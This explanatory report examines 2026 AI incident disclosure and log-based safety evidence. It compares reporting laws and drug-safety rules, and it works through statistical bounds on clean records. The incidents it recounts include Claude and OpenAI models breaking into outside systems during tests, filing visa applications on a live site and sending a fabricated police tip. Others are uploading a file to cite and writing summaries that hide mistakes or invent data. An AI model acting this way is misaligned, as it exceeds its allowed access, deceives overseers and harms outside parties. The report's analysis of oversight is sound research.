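The July search also missed a case. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found this set in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

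By then Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Milder incidents took longer to find. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete applications for US visas on the State Department's live website, when it was supposed to fill in a practice form. The department processed none of them. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May and 19 to August 2026, so the model filed most of them after Anthropic had begun its search. According to Anthropic's post, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), the company started with hacking tests and only later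 looked at tests that deliberately gave models internet access.

In another test, on 18 July, Claude sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic noticed the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. A spam filter had stopped the tip before any detective read it, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

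OpenAI found some incidents just as slowly. On 16 September it published six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its rules for disclosing cases in which its models act in ways nobody intended. One report concerned an unreleased model that uploaded a file to the internet so that it would have something to cite. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the upload to October 2025. OpenAI discovered it on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and reported it almost four months later.

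In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this in September. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

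| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July (organisations), 30 July (public) |
| A fourth break-in during Anthropic's tests | January 2026 | August | September |
| 20 visa applications by a Claude model | May and August 2026 | By early October | 8 October |
| A false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |
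| A file uploaded by an OpenAI model | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September |
| An OpenAI agent's access to the Medicare portal | June 2026 | About a month before it told the government | September |

Most of these incidents happened in tests or internal runs, not while customers were using a released product. Test logs should be easy for a company to examine, because it owns the transcripts and no customer's contract prevents its staff from reading them. If Anthropic had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, as it normally does with customers' conversations with its most capable models, the July search would have reached back only to late June. It would have missed the April break-in, and nobody would have found the January one in August.

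Anthropic normally screens customer traffic with classifiers, which it left out of these tests and says would have blocked what the models did. That is plausible for hacking, but a classifier designed to detect cyberattacks is less likely to stop a visa form or a made-up tip.

### Who decides that an event matters?

A company can see an event in its logs and still not think outsiders should know about it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach the day after identifying it, but regarded its agents' edits to a public wiki as a research matter. SiliconANGLE quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to discuss in research publications, which people who run wikis do not usually read.

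Under OpenAI's new rules, any employee can flag an incident, and technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that OpenAI intends to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a closer look within 12. If these targets had applied from the day of discovery, the public would have learned of the uploaded file by about mid-June instead of mid-September. Cases that involve third parties go through a slower process, even though third parties have the most use for an early warning.

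Sometimes the company learns of a problem from outside. In April 2026, someone told Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers were using models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors had had access for several weeks, and that Anthropic stopped them within 90 minutes of learning about it. Anthropic could act that quickly because it hosted the models, but it needed the tip to discover the problem.

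Further investigation can also change how a log is interpreted. In July Anthropic described break-ins by its models as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. The two accounts were based on mostly the same transcripts. Anthropic had published the first within a week of starting its search, so the change is partly a result of early disclosure. Drug regulators likewise ask manufacturers to report a suspicion first and correct it later.

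### What a drug manufacturer has to do

In the United States and the European Union, a manufacturer has 15 calendar days to report a serious suspected reaction to a medicine on sale. A reaction is serious if the patient dies, is in danger of dying, needs hospital treatment, suffers lasting disability or has a child with a birth defect, or if something comparably grave happens. For approved prescription drugs in the United States, the 15-day rule covers serious reactions that the label does not list, and the manufacturer includes others in periodic reports. The European rule covers all serious reactions, and the manufacturer has 90 days to report non-serious ones that occur in the EU. In clinical trials, the limit is seven days for an unexpected reaction that kills a patient or threatens life.

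Under the European guidelines, the reporting period starts when anyone who works for the drug company, even a sales representative, learns the four minimum facts that make a report valid. The company must send what it has without waiting to work out the cause, then follow up when it learns more. OpenAI did the reverse in Australia, investigating before it reported.

Manufacturers must also look for adverse reactions. American rules require them to review safety information from any source, including scientific papers and studies by others. European rules require every company to have a qualified person responsible for drug safety at all times, and to keep a file describing how its safety monitoring works. Inspectors can visit the company, read that file and compare the reports it received with the ones it sent on. A company that breaks these rules can lose approval for the drug in the United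 States or, for medicines authorised centrally in Europe, be fined up to 5% of its EU turnover.

An inspection in 2012 shows why regulators don't rely on the deadlines alone. British inspectors found that Roche had about 80,000 reports from an American patient-support programme, going back to 1997, that it had not assessed as possible drug reactions, including 15,161 reports of deaths. Roche had the records, much as Anthropic had its transcripts, but nobody had examined them properly. The European Medicines Agency later concluded that the missing reports did not change the known safety of the medicines, but without the inspection, regulators might not have found out whether they did.

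The public databases then let anyone see, with the patients' details removed, part of what the manufacturer told the government.

Duties to report adverse drug reactions mainly bind manufacturers, but manufacturers never hear about most reactions. An AI company, by contrast, may already have evidence of an incident among hundreds of millions of transcripts without knowing it, so a duty to report what it knows would do little unless the company also had to search them.

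### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

No US federal law clearly requires an AI company to report that its model has broken into somebody's systems, according to Fischer and Presta. The main American rules are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

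1. somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

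A "catastrophic risk" is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Their conclusion is easy to understand from the text of the law, because the breach killed and injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The only arguable criterion is deception of the developer. The agents communicated through channels they had no permission to use, but they did so in a test of hacking, not deception. The state would also have to find that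 this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law does not explain how to measure that.

The same definition leaves out most of the harms discussed so far. The $25 million Arup fraud would have to be 40 times as large to meet the property threshold. If a chatbot's wrong answer about painkillers killed the man with toothache, his death would not be a critical safety incident, because a single death counts only if it results from stolen or altered weights or a loss of control.

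The public learns little from developers' reports. The law exempts the reports from California's public-records rules, although from 2027 the state must publish an anonymised annual summary. A large developer that breaks the law risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but only for incidents that meet its definition. Fischer and Presta write that this definition is essentially the same as California's, as is the one in an Illinois law that also starts in 2027, and that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The bill that New York's legislators first passed in June 2025 was broader. It would have covered a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

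### European law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the drug rules, but so far it has mostly not been put into practice. It treats certain uses as "high-risk", such as sorting job applicants or assessing whether somebody should get credit. These systems must record events automatically, and their providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 obliges providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 21 lets a regulator demand the logs if it gives its reasons.

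Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, which are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days if somebody died and two if critical infrastructure was disrupted. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later efforts to find the cause.

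Few of these rules have any practical effect yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty under Article 55 to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. Signatories promise a first report within two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They also promise to update the report at least every four weeks until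 they have resolved the incident.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta point out that OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, and nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The investigation may settle whether that interpretation is right.

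European law would treat the case of the man with toothache differently from California law. If he died of the overdose in an EU country, the manufacturer of the tablets would have 15 days after learning of his death to report it. If the chatbot's provider had signed the code, it would have 10 days to report after learning that its model was involved. The provider would probably never learn this, whereas the manufacturer might well hear of the death from a hospital.

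### Federal action since October 2026

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded quickly to the visa applications, telling AI companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and prevent a recurrence. It called this "not optional" but, as PJ Media noted, named no penalty. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

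The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so compromises the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause. The practices also define near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and set up channels for reporting both to the government.

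Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, although they fall well short of California's threshold. The federal definition suits logs better, because a company can usually tell from a transcript whether a model exceeded its instructions, but often not whether anybody was hurt.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU drug rules | Any serious suspected reaction | 15 days | In force |
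| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force, but the code is voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | In force |
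| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| US federal practices | Control incidents and near misses | None with a penalty | Voluntary |

Each of the deadlines for AI companies starts when the company learns of the incident, so it never starts for a company that doesn't read its transcripts. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip and nine more to report it. If the tip had counted as an incident under a 15-day rule, Anthropic would have met the deadline even though it reported the tip 81 days after the event.

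### Who else can read the transcripts?

Drug inspectors can read a manufacturer's safety records whether or not the manufacturer has reported anything. SB 53 gives no American official a comparable routine right to read an AI company's transcripts. In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, but it has no standing access to the developers' logs.

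Most outside access is therefore contractual. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers the four break-ins and lets METR read transcripts from outside the periods of the break-ins and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. METR also investigated the Hugging Face breach, with OpenAI's permission. These arrangements give METR far better access than a reader of company blog posts has, but the company decides whether an investigation takes place and can decline to extend it.

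Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A warning could help a competitor fix the same flaw quickly. The institute found the details of the agreement's use unclear, and the agreement gives people no right to be told when a model has entered their systems.

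### The case for wider duties

GovAI argues that existing rules do not reliably make companies report incidents or let independent investigators examine them. Its September 2026 brief recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover most of the cases in the first table. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, and rules on which data developers must preserve.

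The events of 2026 support several of these proposals. Anthropic changed its mind about its own models between July and September, which is a reason to let somebody else examine the evidence, even though Anthropic corrected itself. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed, and victims who do notice may be unable to tell which company's agent was responsible. Preserving transcripts matters because the January break-in came to light only after seven months, when the transcripts still existed.

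Near misses are more controversial because they hurt nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its definition of an incident, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition as of July 2025. It also compares nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries and discusses how a mandatory threshold and a voluntary channel can work together. A drug company can rarely report near misses, since a patient who almost had a reaction leaves no record of it, whereas an AI company's logs may contain thousands of them.

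### The objections

Transcripts can contain trade secrets, which is a good reason not to publish all of them but a weak reason to withhold them from regulators. A transcript may show how an unreleased model reasons, how a company tests it, or which weaknesses it found in another organisation's systems. Anthropic released one lightly redacted transcript in full and withheld others to protect the organisations concerned. Drug companies give the FDA confidential manufacturing data, which the agency is not allowed to disclose, and SB 53 already keeps incident reports secret.

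Privacy is a stronger objection when an incident involves customers. An investigator who wants to know why a chatbot gave a dangerous answer may need to read what a sick person wrote. If the customer stores the logs, even the provider needs the customer's help to read them. Investigators could start with the flagged exchange, with names removed, and ask for more only if they need it. Few of the 2026 cases raise this difficulty, because the transcripts came from tests, so a law could give investigators access to test transcripts first.

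Another worry is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports. Anthropic's first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, more than the FDA's databases receive in a year. Almost all were harmless, and no government office could read them all. Hospodářské noviny quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the incidents it publishes may prove incidental, because the company prefers to disclose them even when it is unsure what they mean.

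Drug regulators reduce this problem by sorting reports by severity, and AI regulators could do the same. A company might have 15 days to report any case in which a model entered or changed an outsider's system, or sent something to it, without permission. It could report milder cases as a quarterly count, along with the number of transcripts it had searched, which would supply the denominator that drug reports lack. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI has already calculated that about 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes or invent missing data. The other incident reports show that something happened but not how often. A quarterly count would still depend on how thoroughly the company searched, so an inspector would have to check the search as well as the total.

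Hoefer raises a problem that sorting does not solve. A candid report describes what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts led to a week of embarrassing headlines about visas and a murder tip, while a competitor that had not searched its transcripts would have had no findings to disclose. Matias and Zhang similarly argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

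GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences. American aviation has used one for decades. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days usually avoids a penalty from the aviation regulator, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the report. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI version could reduce a company's fines when its model files a visa form by mistake, while still allowing anyone the model injures to sue.

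## How far does a clean log record justify trusting a fixed model?

A clean record is good evidence that recognisable harms are rare in the traffic a provider monitors. It is much weaker evidence about very rare harms, unmonitored traffic or the model's next version.

The argument for relying on a clean record is that a model's weights do not change after release, people use it so heavily that even a rare fault should soon appear, and the provider logs every exchange, so its staff should notice. On this argument, if ten million conversations pass without a dangerous answer, the next ten million should be about as safe. Drug makers could argue similarly, since a drug's molecule does not change either, but they have no such log.

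### The rule of three

Suppose each conversation has the same small probability *p* of containing a certain harm, independently of the others. The chance that *n* conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

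Drug researchers routinely use the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) note in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that regulatory guidance uses the rule of three, rather than the rate of spontaneous reports, to estimate the frequency of reactions that never appeared in trials.

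With ten million conversations and perfect detection, the bound would be 0.3 per million, which no drug trial could approach.

### Harms the classifier misses

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no adverse events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, and how many patients the study followed and for how long. A provider needs to ask the same about its classifiers. If a classifier catches a share *s* of real cases, the provider detects harm at a rate of *p* × *s*, and the bound becomes:

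*p* ≤ 3 / (*s* × *n*)

If a classifier catches half of all cases and finds none in ten million conversations, the upper bound on their rate is 0.6 per million. But the provider must estimate the fraction caught, *s*, without any real cases to check. It could plant artificial ones. If the classifier catches 10 of 20, the 95% range for *s* is 27% to 73%, so the bound could be from 0.4 to 1.1 per million. Real cases may also be harder to recognise than planted ones.

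As *s* approaches zero, the bound becomes uninformative. For off-platform harm such as a painkiller overdose, *s* is close to zero, so even ten million clean conversations are almost no evidence that such harm is rare.

The same formula allows a rough comparison with drugs. If ten million patients took a drug and nobody reported a certain reaction, the median under-reporting rate of 94% would give an upper bound of 5 per million on the reaction's rate, about eight times the figure for the logs. The bound would be higher if doctors report that reaction less often than the median.

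OpenAI has published an example of a nearly clean record. After releasing GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They had decided in advance how to interpret such a result, assuming that the search would find any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample and allowing for up to ten new behaviours. On those assumptions, any new behaviour was rarer than about 29 per million conversations. The rule of three with perfect detection would have given about 4 per million, so the more realistic assumptions raised the upper limit nearly sevenfold. Even these assumptions had limited support, since the team had tested the search on only one past behaviour.

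### Traffic that nobody checks

Some traffic goes unmonitored because of retention contracts or because people run their own copies. Suppose this is 30% of all use, and the harm is 20 times as common there as the bound for monitored traffic, or 12 per million. The overall rate could then be:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 12 ≈ 4 per million

That is nearly seven times the bound from the clean record. Collecting more monitored conversations barely helps:

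| Clean monitored conversations | Bound for monitored traffic (per million) | Possible overall rate (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.6 | 4.02 |
| 100 million | 0.06 | 3.64 |
| 1 billion | 0.006 | 3.60 |

Each extra conversation reduces only the monitored part of the sum. The 3.6 from unmonitored traffic stays the same, because nobody has looked there.

Kaur (2026) states in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean safety test on one set of inputs places no upper limit on the rate of harm in a different set, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. The harm could be confined to inputs that are almost absent from the first set and common in the second. The factor of 20 is only an assumption, and unmonitored traffic could equally be safer. A provider that quotes the 0.6 for all use is also making an assumption, that unmonitored users behave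 like monitored ones.

*Missing data as data* uses the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of residents say they have not been burgled, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% have answered, it is much harder to tell. Even at 99%, that conclusion depends on whether the other 1% did not answer because they were burgled.

Published studies of AI traffic have gaps of this kind. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Anthropic's first search for break-ins also overlooked a set of transcripts.

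A random sample of the unmonitored traffic would help far more than another billion monitored conversations. If a classifier catches half of cases, a sample of 500,000 conversations with none flagged would show that the rate in that traffic is below 12 per million. Customers with retention contracts might agree to have a sample scanned in their own storage, but nobody can draw a random sample from private copies of an open-weight model.

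### Are ten million conversations ten million trials?

The rule of three assumes that every conversation is a separate trial with the same chance of harm. That chance can vary even when the model's weights are fixed, because the system prompt, tools, user and task change. Drugs present the same problem, since a fixed molecule acts differently in different patients. Hammad and colleagues describe how one drug can block the enzyme that breaks down another, so that an ordinary dose becomes toxic. An average over all patients can hide the danger to those who take both. A business that connects a chatbot to a new tool may create a similar interaction, which logs from before the connection won't include.

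Conversations that share a user or a system prompt also resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Kaur corrects for this with the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a million users have ten conversations each and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The ten million conversations then count as about 5.3 million, and the bound rises from 0.6 to 1.1 per million. Kaur calls this a rough approximation, but clustering always makes a clean record less informative.

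The effect is much larger if the system prompt causes the harm. Suppose the ten million conversations come from 100 businesses, each with its own prompt, and a fault appears in every conversation under some prompts and never under others. The clean record then contains 100 trials. By the rule of three, up to 3% of new businesses could have a prompt that triggers the fault.

Williams and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour varies while its weights stay the same. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model with the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during that period, so the study cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the users.

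Models, unlike drugs, face attackers, which is a further reason to doubt that the chance of harm stays constant. If somebody publishes a phrase that gets past a model's safeguards, misuse can rise from almost no cases to thousands overnight, with no warning in the earlier logs.

A shared cause is especially dangerous when a harm takes several steps. Suppose an attacker gets one try at each of two steps, and each try succeeds 1 time in 1,000. If the steps are independent, one attacker in a million completes both. Now suppose instead that one attacker in 1,000 knows a trick that makes both steps succeed, and everyone else fails. Each step still succeeds 1 time in 1,000 on average, but one attacker in 1,000 completes the attack. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this kind to show that a limit on the average success rate of each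 step does not limit the success rate of the whole attack.

They also calculate how many attempts a clean test record can cover when an AI agent keeps trying. In one example, a dangerous task has four stages, and testers start the agent ten times at each stage without success. They want to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports this claim for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports it for only 10. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the testers' starting points, which the tests cannot show.

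### How much of the record carries over to a new version?

Anthropic added three models to its list of those that need additional safeguards: Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5 had been on the list for 83 days when Fable 5.1 was added, and was switched off for 19 of those days. All three are still available, so their records can keep growing, but many customers will move to the newest.

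A short record works fairly well for frequent harms, since a popular model can collect ten million conversations quickly, but it works poorly for slow ones. A million people using a model for 70 days amount to about 190,000 person-years, but none of them has used it for a year. If dependence on a chatbot takes two years to develop, this record would miss it no matter how many users it covered.

The obvious remedy is to count the older versions' records too. How far this is justified depends on the harm, as the rates that Williams and colleagues measured in four successive OpenAI models show:

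| Rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Support for extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The self-harm rate in one version was a good guide to the rate in the next, but the extremism rate was about 18 times as high in GPT-5.1 as in GPT-5, despite GPT-5's almost clean record. The samples for the first three models contained only about 200,000 conversations each, so the extremism rates must be based on very few cases.

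The upper bound on a new version's failure rate depends heavily on how much credit the old version's record gets. Suppose the old version has 100 million clean conversations and its successor has 2 million, with perfect detection. If the old record counts in full, the bound for the new version is 0.03 failures per million conversations. If each old conversation counts as a tenth of a new one, the bound is 0.25, and if the old record counts for nothing, it is 1.5. The highest bound is about 50 times the lowest, and the logs don't contain the information needed to choose between them.

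Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked on this problem for years. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor specifies only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic result from any prior that fits those beliefs. Researchers have applied this method to replacement software and to software moved to a new environment. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses it to account for an assessor's doubts about whether tests are independent. These methods prevent unjustified optimism, but someone still has to decide how similar the old and new systems or environments are.

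Drug regulators usually do not require a manufacturer to repeat the large trials for a reformulated tablet if it can show that the new tablet produces nearly the same concentration of the drug in the blood, normally between 80% and 125% of the old one's. The old safety record then carries over, because blood concentration largely determines what a familiar molecule does to the body. No comparable measurement exists for a language model. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, scored well on standard tests before OpenAI released it.

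Even small changes to a drug can cause new harm. In 1998 the manufacturer of Eprex, an injected treatment for anaemia, replaced a stabiliser in the version it sold outside the United States but kept the same active ingredient. Over the next few years doctors reported a sharp rise in cases where patients' immune systems attacked the drug and their bodies stopped making red blood cells. A new model version usually has different weights, which is more like changing the active ingredient than the stabiliser.

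### Staged release, replay and tests for change

A provider can limit the damage while a version's record is short by releasing it in stages. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* lists silent trials, in which the model runs on real cases without anyone acting on its answers, followed by pilots and gradual release. The rule of three can help a provider choose the size of each stage. If a stage of *n* conversations is clean and the classifier catches half of cases, the upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations is 6/*n*. A second stage of the same size could contain up to about six harmful conversations, and one ten times as large could contain up to about 60. These figures don't depend on *n*, so a provider that expands tenfold each time accepts the same risk at each step.

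For a clean record to justify trust, the early users must also resemble the later ones. Anthropic limits its Mythos models to approved partners, which reduces misuse, but a clean record among those partners would be weak evidence of what the public would do with the models.

Replaying old conversations with a new model gives something like a log record before anyone uses the model, but very rare faults seldom appear in that record. To find more of them, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimated fault rate for the oversampling.

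Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses instead. They estimate each query's probability of producing a dangerous answer, even if it has not yet produced one. The highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the sample grows, so researchers can forecast how high they will be among many more queries, much as engineers estimate a hundred-year flood from a shorter series of yearly peaks. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. A drug company has no equivalent, because a patient who nearly had a reaction looks the same as one who was never at risk. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the sample.

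In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose that hospitals use formal tests to compare data from before and after release. The first test checks whether the patients, or the relationship between their data and their diagnoses, have changed. If so, a second test checks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin. Unlike informal checks by clinicians, both tests have known error rates. Dolin and colleagues also look for declines in particular groups of patients, which an average can hide.

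Such tests could warn a provider that an old clean record no longer applies. But the second test assumes that performance has not fallen too far unless there is strong evidence that it has. Suppose a model was 90% accurate at approval and the hospital accepts a drop of five points. With 100 newly diagnosed cases, the test would miss a fall to 80% more often than not. The rule for reformulated tablets instead requires the manufacturer to show that the two tablets are similar. A provider that wants to use a clean record as proof of safety should have to meet the same kind of standard.

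Correct diagnoses are also expensive and slow to obtain. Dolin and colleagues do not cover chatbots or other generative models, and they leave these models' variable answers and changing prompts for future work.

### Rare and very severe harms

Logs let providers bound the rates of much rarer harms than laboratory tests can. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, while a provider may have ten million conversations or more. But a clean record is less informative about rarer harms, because it would probably have been clean even if the model sometimes caused them. Kaur calculates how many clean trials would cut the odds that a model has a given harm rate, rather than half that rate, by a factor of ten. It takes 458 trials for a rate of 1 in 100 and about 460,000 for 1 in 100,000. The same formula gives 4.6 billion for 1 in a billion.

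Heavier use does not solve this when the harm is severe. Suppose a provider perfectly monitors all *n* of its conversations for a year and finds no case. The rule of three then limits the rate to 3/*n* per conversation, so another year of equal use could bring up to three cases. A provider with a hundred times as many conversations would get a bound a hundred times lower per conversation, but still up to three cases a year. That would be an excellent result for wrong painkiller doses but a terrible one for attacks that kill more than 50 people. Even ten clean years would allow about one such attack every three years.

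Waiting for evidence of harm is more dangerous with AI models than with drugs. A toxic drug usually harms one patient at a time, so a regulator can withdraw it after a few cases. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the first harm recorded in the log may already be catastrophic.

Deliberate testing can provide evidence about such harms faster. In an illustration by Kaur, a team of skilled testers would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A failure is therefore nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. To confirm the 90% figure, the provider has to have the team test a model known to have the dangerous ability. The calculation also fails if the model recognises the test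 and hides what it can do.
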